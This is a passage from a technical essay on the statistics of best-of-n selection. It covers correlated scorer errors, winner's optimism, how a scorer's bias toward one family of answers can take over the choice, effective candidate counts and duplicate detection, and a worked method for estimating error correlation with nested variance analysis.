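winner's quality gain = (1 − ρ_Q) / √w × m_n

winner's optimism = (1 − ρ_E) / √w × m_n

The optimism here is averaged over prompts, and the prompt-wide errors average to zero across them. The table gives the results for n = 16, where m_n is 1.77. The last column is the quality gain with a perfect scorer.

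| Correlation between candidates | Quality gain | Winner's optimism | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 in errors only | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 in qualities only | 0.72 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 in both | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.25 |

In this table, correlated errors improve the choice and correlated qualities make it worse. If half of the error variance is shared by all candidates for a prompt, only the other half can cause a wrong choice. If half of the quality variance is shared, the candidates differ less in quality, and the scorer's errors more easily hide those differences. When both correlations are 0.5, the scorer ranks candidates as well as it does when both are zero, achieving 71% of the perfect gain in either case. However, the perfect gain is smaller at 0.5 because the candidates are more alike.

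These comparisons hold the total error variance fixed, so a correlation of 0.5 turns half of the existing error into prompt-wide error, which does not affect the ranking. Adding prompt-wide error to the existing error does not improve the ranking. For example, if errors with variance 1 within each prompt gain a prompt-wide part with variance 1, the total variance is 2 and the correlation is 0.5, but the quality gain and the average optimism both stay at 1.25. Two scorers with the same error correlation can therefore differ in how well they choose. The accuracy of the ranking depends on how the variance of the error within a prompt compares with the variance of quality within that prompt.

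*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes an overstated score from a poor choice in experiments where a company tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best results. The winner's estimate can exceed the winner's own true value, which corresponds to the winner's optimism, or it can exceed the true value of the best treatment. The difference between the two true values is the *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best treatment.

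In best-of-n, a prompt-wide error of b adds b to both kinds of overstatement but leaves the regret unchanged. Raising the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.5, with total variance fixed, reduces the regret. In the example with 16 candidates, it falls from about half a standard deviation of quality to about a third. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that methods for correcting one of these quantities could perform badly on another. Prompt-wide error matters to a developer who wants an accurate estimate of the winner's quality, but not to one who only wants the best answer in the pool.

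### How a favored family takes over the choice

An error shared by one family of candidates, such as answers in the same format, does not cancel when they are compared with candidates from another family. If a scorer overrates one format by c, an answer in that format outscores a better answer in another format whenever their quality differs by less than c and their other errors are equal.

A reward model can make such an error even when its training comparisons are consistent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters whose choices depend partly on habits, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores fit a set of preferences perfectly if the advantages around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, add up to zero. A steady preference for one format meets this condition. The reward model then fits the comparisons perfectly,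 but its scores include a bonus for that format. It reverses the order of two answers whenever the bonus outweighs the difference in how much the raters would have valued them on reflection.

Even a rare family of answers can determine the choice in a large pool. Suppose that 5% of a policy's answers to a prompt contain a certain wrong feature, and that the scorer ranks every answer with this feature above every answer without it. The winner has the feature whenever at least one of the n candidates does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. To see the effect on quality, assume that every answer with the feature has quality −1. The other answers have normally distributed quality with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly.

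| n | Probability that the winner has the wrong feature | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.22 |
| 64 | 96% | −0.87 |

The last column combines the two possibilities. With 16 candidates, for example, the pool lacks the feature with probability 0.44, and the winner then has expected quality m_16 = 1.77. Otherwise the winner's quality is −1. Enlarging the pool helps at first, because the best ordinary answer improves and the pool probably still lacks the feature. Enlarging it further lowers the expected quality, and with 64 candidates the user would do much better to take one answer at random. This is a simple way to produce the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curve, which normal errors cannot explain.

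An error shared by one family of candidates adds to the pooled error correlation only through any change it makes to the prompt's average error. A developer could therefore measure a high error correlation, conclude that most of the error is harmless, and still select a worse candidate because the scorer overrates a small family.

Average accuracy may not reveal the problem either. The scorer in this example misorders two random answers only if exactly one of them has the feature, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. It therefore orders more than 90% of pairs correctly, yet with a pool of 64 it returns a wrong answer 96% of the time. Sriraman and Block proved a guarantee for scorers with a small pairwise error, but it requires a well-chosen pool size n, so it does not cover pools that are too large.

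The feature takes over more slowly if the scorer's bonus for it is modest. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 among answers with the feature and among those without it, and the feature raises the mean by 1. The feature appears in 5% of all answers, 27% of those that score above 2, 47% of those above 3 and 69% of those above 4. Since only about one answer in 400 scores above 3, answers with the feature would not win most of the time in a pool of ordinary size, but they would win far more often than 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that larger pools make it easier to find answers that exploit the scorer's errors.

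In a small programming experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the top-scoring candidate's true quality eventually fell as the pool grew. Each task had a hidden program of four operations, chosen from six, and a candidate's true quality was the fraction of eight test cases that it matched. The scorer was a simple regression on the program's length, its operations and its adjacent pairs of operations, trained on 1,000 labeled programs per task. It never ran the programs, so it could overrate a whole group of them for containing a certain pair. Averaged over 60 tasks, the top-scoring candidate's true quality was 0.079 with one candidate, peaked with about 512 and fell to 0.104 with 2,048. Selection by running the programs reached 0.831. In a larger programming domain, quality leveled off but did not fall, so a decline is not inevitable.

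The harm also depends on the quality of the favored answers. If the scorer overrates a format whose answers are as good as the others, a takeover by that family mainly wastes candidates. Only answers in the family can then win, and because they all share the same family error, it doesn't affect which of them is chosen. If the family makes up 5% of a pool of 64, it has about three candidates, so selection gains only about as much as it would from a pool of three.

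Underrating a rare family of answers does little damage by comparison. If a verifier gives very low scores to the 5% of answers that use decimals, a pool of 16 loses about one candidate, and the expected maximum falls by about 0.03. The error becomes serious if most of the good answers belong to that family.

### Unequal correlations

The √(1 − ρ) formula requires every pair of errors to have the same correlation. Slepian's inequality does not, though it still assumes normal errors. It compares two sets of normal variables with mean zero and the same variances. If each pair in one set is at least as highly correlated as the corresponding pair in the other, the expected maximum of the more correlated set is no larger. *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* states the inequality in this form. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster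 Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses a version for probabilities, in which higher correlations make it more likely that all the variables stay below given levels. An extremely large top error therefore becomes less likely.

The Sudakov–Fernique inequality covers prompt-wide error added on top of existing error. Slepian's inequality does not, because the addition increases the variances. The lecture notes *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) state that if the average squared difference between each pair of variables is at least as large in one set as in the other, so is the expected maximum. Adding the same prompt-wide error to every candidate leaves these differences unchanged, so the expected maximum stays the same.

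*Some Comparisons for Gaussian Processes* extends comparisons of this kind to variables with different means, which can represent candidates of different quality. The extension limits the expected top score, and so how far that score exceeds the best candidate's quality. It does not directly limit how far the winner's score exceeds the winner's own quality, because the winner may not be the best candidate.

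None of these results limits the damage from the favored family above. Its errors are far from normally distributed, since most candidates have no family error and a few have a large one. Suppose 5% of candidates have an error of c and the rest have none. The standard deviation is 0.22c, and with 16 candidates the expected largest error is 0.51c above the average error. That is 2.34 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for normally distributed errors.

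### Bounds for any distribution of errors

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves new upper bounds on the expected maximum of errors with mean zero and any distribution. The new bounds cover independent errors that may have different distributions, and errors in which no pair has a negative correlation. The bounds for errors with any dependence and for independent errors with the same distribution were already known. All these bounds are *sharp*, meaning some distribution reaches them exactly.

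The paper expresses each bound as a multiple of the square root of the total variance. The table converts them to the case where the n errors have an average variance of 1.

| Errors | Bound on the expected maximum | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | √(n − 1) | 1.73 | 3.87 |
| No negative correlations | (n − 1)/√n | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Independent | √((n − 1)/2) | 1.22 | 2.74 |
| Independent, same distribution | (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) | 1.13 | 2.69 |
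| Independent, standard normal (actual value) | m_n | 1.03 | 1.77 |

The bound for errors without negative correlations is higher than the bound for independent errors because uncorrelated errors can still depend strongly on one another. Jointly normal errors are an exception. They are independent if they are uncorrelated, and positive correlation reduces their expected maximum.

In the paper's extreme example, one of four candidates, chosen at random, gets an error of +1.5, and the others each get −0.5. The largest error is therefore always 1.5. Drawing each candidate's error independently from the same distribution would give a lower expected maximum, because sometimes several candidates would get +1.5, when only one can be chosen, and sometimes none would. Each pair of errors in the example has a covariance of −0.25. Adding a common error of +0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability, to all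 four candidates raises every variance and covariance by 0.25, so every covariance becomes zero and every variance becomes 1. The common error averages zero and does not affect the ranking, so the expected maximum is still 1.5, the bound in the table.

The high bound thus comes from a hidden arrangement that ensures exactly one lucky candidate, and positive correlation has no part in it. Positive correlation still lowers the possible maximum. For errors with variance 1 and the same correlation ρ between every pair, a more general inequality in the paper reduces to

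expected largest error ≤ √(1 − ρ) × (n − 1)/√n

This is the same factor of √(1 − ρ) as in the normal case, but here it applies to a bound that holds for any distribution.

With a fixed scorer, separately sampled candidates have independent, identically distributed errors for a given prompt, so they cannot have the arrangement in the extreme example, and the bound in the fourth row applies. For 16 candidates, the expected largest error is at most 2.69 within-prompt standard deviations above the prompt's average error. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the bound also limits the winner's optimism relative to that average. The example with a 5% family comes fairly close to the bound, at 2.34. The higher bounds are relevant when a model writes the candidates in one response or a judge reads the whole pool at once.

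Viakhirev and colleagues tested their bounds by selecting among model configurations rather than sampled answers. One set of candidates consisted of eight configurations of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different prompts and sampling settings. A configuration's error was the difference between its accuracy on a small random sample of questions and its accuracy on the full set. For a fixed number of questions, they compared having every configuration answer all of them with having each answer its own smaller sample.

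A comparison of eight configurations used 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The winner's measured accuracy exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 percentage points when all the configurations answered the same 64 questions. The gap was 18.87 points when each answered its own set of eight questions. Sharing questions helps partly because an unusually hard sample lowers every configuration's accuracy, and this common error largely cancels. But each configuration also answers eight times as many questions, which reduces its error even without cancellation.

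The expected largest error can be used to roughly separate the effect of sharing questions from the effect of having more of them. It was 24.07 points with separate questions and 5.15 with shared ones, a ratio of 4.7. Having eight times as many questions accounts for a factor of √8, or 2.8. The remaining factor of about 1.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 in the √(1 − ρ) formula. This correlation comes from the difficulty of the questions, so it can't be used to estimate the error correlation of a reward model or judge.

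## Counting near-duplicates and effective candidates

Extra candidates add less to a pool when they resemble the ones already there. A pool's *effective count* is the number of independent candidates that would give the same result, and it depends on what the candidates are used for. At a correlation of 0.5, 64 candidates are equivalent to about 2 independent ones for estimating an average and about 13 for finding the highest score.

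### Averages

Survey statisticians need an effective count when they interview several people from one household, because members of a household tend to resemble one another. Four interviews in one household therefore provide less information about the population than one interview in each of four households. Bay and Yearick apply the statistician Leslie Kish's correction for this resemblance to language models, treating each problem as a household and the attempts at it as the members.

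The correction comes from the variance of an average. Let n errors each have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. Their sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², from n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ is Kish's *design effect*. For independent errors, the variance of the average is σ² divided by their number, so

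effective count for averages = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the scoring errors of n candidates have pairwise correlation ρ, the effective number of candidates is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With n = 64 and ρ = 0.5, this is 64/32.5, or 1.97. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, and it reaches about half that limit when n is about 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and the tenth candidate adds about 0.26 to the effective number while the hundredth adds 0.008. If the correlation varies between pairs, the formula still holds with the average correlation as ρ.

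Since ρ is the correlation pooled across prompts, the formula applies to averages across prompts, such as accuracy on a benchmark. The pooled correlation of correctness in the Llama 3 logs was between 0.41 and 0.61, and Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 attempts at a problem were equivalent to only about two independent attempts. Suppose a developer samples 64 attempts at each of 500 problems and the correlation is 0.4. The attempts at each problem are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, so all 32,000 attempts estimate the model's accuracy on problems of that kind about as precisely as one attempt at each of 1,220 problems would. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend adding problems rather than attempts.

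The limit does not apply to someone who cares only about those 500 problems or about a single prompt. Separately sampled candidates are independent once the prompt is fixed, so all 64 count toward an estimate of that prompt's average, though they provide no information about other prompts.

### The best score

For selection, the relevant quantity is the expected maximum, which is √(1 − ρ) × m_n for equally correlated normal errors with variance 1. The effective count for the best score is therefore the pool size n′ that satisfies

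m_n′ = √(1 − ρ) × m_n

With n = 64 and ρ = 0.5, the right side is 0.71 × 2.34 = 1.66. This lies between m_12 = 1.63 and m_13 = 1.67, so the effective count is about 13. Using Kish's count of 2 instead would give an expected maximum of 0.56, about a third of the correct value.

Unlike Kish's count, this one has no upper limit as long as ρ is below 1, because the expected maximum keeps growing with n, although slowly. Replacing m_n with √(2 ln n) on both sides gives n′ = n^(1−ρ), which is roughly right for very large pools but crude at ordinary sizes. It gives 8 instead of 13 for the pool of 64, and even for a pool of a million it gives 1,000 instead of about 2,000.

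The table compares the counts at ρ = 0.5. Its last column is for a separate example, explained below, in which a policy has ten possible answers.

| n | Count for averages | Count for the best score | n^(1−ρ) | Expected distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 13 | 8 | 9.0 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 27 | 16 | 10.0 |

A low effective count for the best score is helpful when it comes from correlated errors, because they reduce winner's optimism, but harmful when it comes from correlated qualities, because selection then improves quality less, even with a perfect scorer. The count also assumes that the total variance is fixed. If the best score is instead measured in within-prompt standard deviations, a pool of 64 counts as 64 however correlated the candidates are.

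### Variety

A user who wants different answers to choose from, or a verifier that can recognize a correct answer when one turns up, needs variety. Let p_k be the probability that a candidate gives answer k. The pool contains that answer at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_k)ⁿ, which is the coverage formula applied to a particular answer. Adding these probabilities gives

expected number of distinct answers = sum over k of [1 − (1 − p_k)ⁿ]

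Suppose that one answer has probability 0.7 and nine others divide the remaining 0.3 equally. A pool of 16 then contains 4.8 distinct answers on average, and a pool of 64 contains 9.0. The common answer is almost certain to appear in either pool. Each rare answer has a 42% chance of appearing in the smaller pool and an 89% chance in the larger one, so enlarging the pool helps a great deal if the correct answer is rare.

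Another common measure of variety, the inverse-square count, is 1 divided by the probability that two candidates agree. That probability is the sum of the squared p_k, and the count is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same probability. In the example, the sum is 0.7² + 9 × 0.033² ≈ 0.5, so the count is about 2. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) uses this measure for repeated training documents and traces the probability of agreement to a 1949 paper by Simpson.

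The inverse-square count is far below 9.0 because squaring gives rare answers almost no weight. It also doesn't depend on how many candidates the policy generates. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) uses this count to estimate how often text sequences repeat, by replacing an uneven distribution with a uniform one that has the same sum of squares. The replacement is exact for two candidates, but for 16 candidates in the example it predicts 2 distinct answers instead of 4.8.

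The inverse-square count is closely related to Kish's formula. Suppose a scorer gives each of the ten answers its own error, and a user who does not know these errors treats them as independent, with mean zero and equal variance. Two candidates give the same answer, and so have the same error, half the time, which makes the correlation between their errors 0.5. Kish's count is then 1.97 for 64 candidates and approaches the inverse-square count, 2, as the number of candidates grows. However, the pool contains about nine distinct answers, each with an independent error, and the largest error in the pool is the largest of these. For errors of this kind, the effective count for the best score is therefore the number of distinct answers.

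*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* finds a similar limit for training data. If documents fall into K equally common groups of equivalent documents, and the training updates from two documents in the same group have correlation ρ, the number of effectively independent updates levels off at K/ρ.

Estimating the inverse-square count from the squared observed proportions tends to give too low a figure when the pool is small, because chance repetition makes the answers look more concentrated than they are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) shows the size of this bias for lottery tickets with six numbers from 1 to 49. A perfectly random generator has a true count of 49, but in simulations the median estimate was 38.5 from 26 tickets and 41.5 from 39.

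The *agreement rate*, the fraction of pairs in the pool that give the same answer, is a better starting point because on average it equals the probability that two samples agree. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2027) gives the example of four samples, three of which agree. Three of the six pairs match, so the agreement rate is 1/2 and its inverse is 2. Using the observed proportions, 3/4 and 1/4, would give 1.6. If no pair matches, the inverse is infinite, which means only that the pool is too small to measure repetition.

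### Copies and lucky scores

A deterministic scorer gives identical texts the same score, so an exact copy of a candidate cannot raise the maximum score and only wastes the computation that generated it. An answer that appears 45 times has no advantage over one that appears twice.

If a judge is noisy, so that its score for the same text varies from one reading to the next, each extra copy of an answer adds another chance of a high score. Suppose two answers deserve the same score, and the judge's scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pool contains 45 copies of one answer and two of the other. Each of the 47 copies is equally likely to score highest, so the common answer wins 96% of the time. Its highest score is on average 1.1 above what it deserves, compared with 0.28 for the rare answer. The rare answer would have to deserve about 0.8 more to win roughly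 half the time.

Repetition therefore makes best-of-n with a noisy judge partly a majority vote. This helps when the policy's most common answer is correct, which was true for only about 45% of the MATH problems in Bay and Yearick's log of a small model. Averaging the scores of identical copies, instead of keeping the highest, would reduce the noise.

Most repeated candidates are not exact copies. A *near-duplicate* is a candidate so similar to another that the two get nearly the same score. If k near-duplicates have independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the best of them is expected to score s × m_k above their average, where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws. Choosing among them is still useful if the small score differences reflect quality. But if the differences reflect only the effect of wording on the score, a deterministic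 scorer has the same bias toward common answers as a noisy judge.

### Ways to define a duplicate

The definition of a near-duplicate depends on the scorer, but developers usually look for duplicates by comparing the candidates themselves. The results vary widely with the comparison method.

Exact matching misses most of the repetition in free text. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 750 responses included only 18 groups of identical texts, although 80.5% compared time to a river. A scorer that overrates river metaphors would overrate most of these responses, and counting identical texts would not reveal that risk.

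Matching final answers works better for mathematics. In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 16 solutions per problem from each of four reasoning models, on more than 100 mathematics and science problems. On average, more than 80% of pairs had the same final answer, and for GLM-4.5-Air 94.5% did. On a single problem, 80% agreement would give an inverse-square count of only 1.25.

Tu and colleagues' description of this agreement as wasted computation is only partly fair, because a good policy should keep giving the same correct answer on an easy problem. An average over easy and hard problems also gives little information about the problems where the candidates disagree, the only ones where selection can change the final answer.

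Counting distinct final answers can undercount or overcount the distinct candidates. Two solutions that reach the same number by different methods are duplicates for a vote, but a judge that reads the reasoning may accept one and reject the other. A program that compares strings counts a fraction and the equal decimal as two answers. Any program that groups final answers needs an equivalence check, and can make the same mistakes as a rule-based verifier.

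Bay and Yearick's measurements show much less repetition than Tu and colleagues'. On the 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a median of about 13 effective answers among 256 attempts, by the inverse-square count. The number of distinct answers must have been at least that large, and was probably much larger, because this count gives rare answers little weight, though Bay and Yearick describe the 13 as distinct values. A count of 13 means that two attempts agree only about 8% of the time, so the answers are sharply concentrated, as Bay and Yearick call them, only relative to the 256 attempts.

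Ability probably explains much of the difference. The small model was correct on only about 27% of attempts, but its wrong answers were scattered, so the most common answer was often correct even on problems where most attempts failed. The accuracy of choosing the most common answer leveled off at 45% by about 64 attempts, while coverage kept rising, to 88% at 256. The later attempts therefore added almost nothing to voting, though they would still help anyone with a reliable verifier.

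For open-ended text, researchers often compare *embeddings*, vectors a model computes to represent a text's meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs from the same model. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Their own models averaged 0.805 on requests for metaphors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a different embedding model and also found that each of 38 models gave similar responses when asked the same thing 50 times.

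Responses to the same prompt have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues grouped responses by idea, once with a clustering algorithm and once with a language model that read the texts. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, so merging every pair above that threshold would combine many different ideas. In the language model's groups, a pair with the same idea was more similar than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

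The number of clusters is also unstable. Three clustering algorithms applied to the same responses found from 4 to 52 clusters per topic. Embeddings do even worse on unfinished answers. When Tu and colleagues compared the openings of two solutions, embedding similarity was barely better than chance at predicting whether their final answers would match, scoring 0.58 on the same scale.

A person or a language model can instead judge whether two responses are equivalent, but has to decide how finely to divide them. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. They counted the labels with an entropy-based formula, whose result falls between those of the other measures of variety (3.6 for the policy with ten answers). They got 6.23 effective comparisons, but only 1.86 when they excluded responses that offered a menu of several metaphors. Merging "ocean"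 and "tide" into "river" would have changed the count again. The labels were fairly consistent. Among 118 pairs of identical texts, the model labeled the two texts differently in only two pairs, and neither difference concerned the object of comparison.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names does not count as new. A classifier trained on human judgments agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs. On prompts that invite varied answers, 20 models averaged between 1.76 and 6.74 distinct responses in ten attempts. These models date from about 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

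In the Gemma 2 family, the average number of distinct responses fell from 5.66 for the smallest model to 3.03 for the largest. The Llama 3 models showed a similar but less regular pattern. The smallest Llama model had the most distinct responses of all, but it scored below several less varied models on a measure that combined novelty and quality.

For best-of-n, we can check any of these definitions directly against the scores. If the scores of supposed duplicates differ nearly as much as those of other candidates for the same prompt, they are not near-duplicates for that scorer. If apparently different candidates always get nearly the same score, the scorer is not distinguishing between them, and adding more of them will not improve the selection much.

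Repetition helps predict how much a model will gain from best-of-n, but other properties matter too. Zhang and Li studied 56 combinations of model, training method and task, with 64 samples per prompt. Their predictor used four statistics: how much the share of the most common answer varied between prompts, the median entropy of the answers, the variation in response length, and how early the first correct sample appeared. Its ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by measured gain, higher than the correlation for agreement rate alone. Finding the first correct sample requires known answers, so a developer cannot calculate that statistic from the samples alone. An earlier version with 18 statistics failed to transfer from mathematics to programming, where its rank correlation was negative.

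### Correcting the divergence formula

Repeated answers also affect the accuracy of log n − (n − 1)/n, the usual formula for the divergence between best-of-n output and the policy's ordinary output. The formula gives every candidate its own percentile, but an answer with probability p occupies a band of percentiles of width p. The winner's density at percentile u, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is higher at the top of the band than at the bottom, and the formula includes this variation in the divergence. Every point in the band is the same text, so only the band's total probability matters. Averaging the density over the band can reduce the divergence but never increase it, so the formula is an upper bound.

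Beirami and colleagues give a tighter version of their limit on the error that uses the sum of the squared answer probabilities instead of the probability of the most likely answer. The formula then exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) divided by the inverse-square count. For 16 candidates, this guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only if the policy's inverse-square count is at least 4,800. The count must treat only identical texts as duplicates. Differently worded solutions with the same final answer do not invalidate the formula unless the scorer also gives them equal scores.

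They also derive a better upper bound. Let ε be the policy's probability of the answer that the scorer ranks highest, and let q = (1 − ε)ⁿ be the probability that the pool lacks it. The divergence is then at most

q × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/ε)

As the pool grows, q approaches zero and the bound approaches log(1/ε). Once the pool almost certainly contains the top-ranked answer, further candidates hardly change what the system returns.

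The table applies this bound to the policy with ten answers, assuming that it writes only the answer itself.

| n | Usual formula | Better bound if the common answer ranks highest | Better bound if a rare answer ranks highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.36 | 1.83 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.36 | 3.40 |

The usual formula is already badly wrong with 16 candidates if the common answer scores highest. If a rare answer scores highest, the formula needs only a small correction until the pool is likely to contain several copies of it.

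A developer may not know which possible answer the scorer would rank highest. Beirami and colleagues suggest instead using the policy's probability of the answer that best-of-n returned, and averaging the result over repeated runs. They conjecture that this average is still an upper bound, and it was in tens of thousands of randomly generated examples. In tests with a Gemma model, the estimate was much closer to the true value than the usual formula on prompts with predictable responses, such as a question about the capital of France, where the usual formula was too high even with about 20 candidates.

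Repetition also lowers the rate at which the best of n candidates beats a single random answer from the policy. Without ties, this rate is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues show that when ties count as half a win, the rate falls short of this by at most (n − 1)/2 times the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. With two equally likely answers, the rate cannot exceed 75%, because half of all random answers tie with the best one.

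The usual formula overstates the divergence, so plotting quality against it makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. The same problem affects Gao and colleagues' curve, d(α − βd), on tasks with short answers. Its variable d, the square root of the usual formula, keeps growing with the pool after the returned answer has stopped changing, so the fitted curve could predict a decline in quality that cannot occur.

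## Measuring error correlation in a pool of candidates

To estimate the correlation between score errors, a developer needs several scored answers per prompt and an independent judgment of each answer's quality. The calculation is short, but real errors are harder to obtain because most published data contain only scores or verdicts.

### Sampling, labeling and computing errors

The developer first samples several candidates for each of many prompts, with the same policy and settings as the system under study. For N prompts with k candidates each and normally distributed errors, the standard error of the estimated correlation is roughly

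(1 − ρ)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) × √(2 / (k(k − 1)N))

where ρ is the true correlation. At ρ = 0.5, a budget of 800 labeled answers gives a standard error of 0.038 when divided into 400 pairs, 0.036 as 200 groups of four and 0.043 as 100 groups of eight. Groups of four or more also allow comparisons between families of answers to one prompt.

Each answer then needs a reference label from a source other than the scorer, such as human raters or a more thorough set of tests. Asking the same judge again is not enough, because a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once will usually accept it again, and a label based on its majority verdict would hide the error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven language models judge the same answers ten times each. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation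 between repeated verdicts on one answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. These figures describe repeated verdicts on one answer, so they cannot be used to estimate the correlation between errors on different answers.

Before calculating the correlation, the developer computes each candidate's error. For a verifier, the error is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a numerical score, the developer standardizes the scores and the labels, each with its own mean and standard deviation from the whole data set, and then subtracts the label from the score. Standardizing each prompt separately would remove the error shared by all of a prompt's candidates, because it subtracts the prompt's average.

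### Splitting the variance into three parts

Suppose a judge and a panel of human raters both score answers from 0 to 100. A policy gives four answers to each of four prompts, some as bulleted lists and some as prose. The table shows each answer's error, which is the judge's score minus the panel's rating. The second-to-last column is the sum of the squared distances of a prompt's four errors from their mean. The last column is the same sum, but with each distance measured from the mean error of the answer's own family (lists or prose) within that prompt.

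| Prompt | Errors on lists | Errors on prose | Mean error | Squares around prompt mean | Squares around family means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3 | 3, 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| C | 0, −1, −2 | −5 | −2 | 14 | 2 |
| D | 1, −1 | −1, −3 | −1 | 8 | 4 |

The overall mean error is 0. The *between-prompt mean square* measures how widely the prompt means scatter. Their squared distances from the overall mean add up to 9 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 14. Multiplying by the four candidates per prompt gives 56, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of prompts, gives 18.67. The *within-prompt mean square* estimates the variance of the errors within a prompt. It is the sum of the fifth column, 44, divided by 12 (16 candidates minus 4 prompt means), which gives 3.67.

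The prompt means would scatter somewhat even if the prompts had no errors in common, simply because each is an average of a few noisy values. In that case the two mean squares would be equal on average. Prompt-wide error raises the between-prompt mean square by k times its variance, so that variance is (18.67 − 3.67)/4 = 3.75. The intraclass correlation is its share of the total, 3.75/(3.75 + 3.67) = 0.51. A single formula gives the same result:

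intraclass correlation = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within)

where "between" and "within" are the two mean squares.

The last column separates family errors from candidate-specific ones. Its entries add up to 12, and dividing by 8 (16 answers minus eight family means) gives a candidate-specific variance of 1.5. The rest of the within-prompt variance, 3.67 − 1.5 = 2.17, comes from family errors. The prompt-wide, family and candidate-specific parts are 51%, 29% and 20% of the total. The judge favors lists over prose by two to four points on every prompt. The correlation of 0.51 does not reveal this bias, which makes up more than half of the variance that affects the ranking.

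This is a *nested* analysis of variance, because each family lies inside one prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the same structure for reworded versions of test questions, and notes that run-to-run variation in a model's answers adds to the part attributed to wording. Here, the judge's random noise adds to the candidate-specific part, unless the judge scores each answer at least twice. A family with only one candidate provides no information about candidate-specific error. If all of a prompt's candidates belong to one family, the data cannot separate that family's error from the prompt-wide error.

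*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the assumptions behind a similar split: the repetitions are exchangeable, the effects are additive, and the random effects are independent with mean zero. Separate sampling makes the candidates exchangeable, but nothing guarantees the other assumptions. For example, if a scorer overrates lists only on medical questions, a single family variance averages over prompts with a large bias and prompts with none.

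### Intervals from whole prompts

Four prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate, as a *bootstrap* shows. It draws four prompts at random from the data, with replacement, keeps all the candidates for each prompt drawn, and repeats the whole calculation. The correlation is 0.66 if the draw is A, A, C and D, but −0.03 if it is B, B, C and D. The middle 95% of the results from many draws form a 95% confidence interval.

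A confidence interval computed by resampling individual answers instead of prompts would usually be too narrow, because it would treat answers with a shared error as independent evidence. Estimates of the correlation can fall slightly below zero by chance, even though the true correlation between separately sampled candidates cannot be negative.

### Xin's results for rule-based verifiers

Xin estimated the correlation with the mean-square formula and a bootstrap of 400 draws. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote eight answers to each of thousands of problems from three mathematics datasets, GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath-103K, which produced 24,998 complete groups. Four rule-based verifiers compared the final answers with the answer key. The strict verifier required identical text, and the loose one ignored spacing and some typesetting commands. The third compared numbers, and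 the most flexible also recognized equivalent fractions, percentages and reordered sets.

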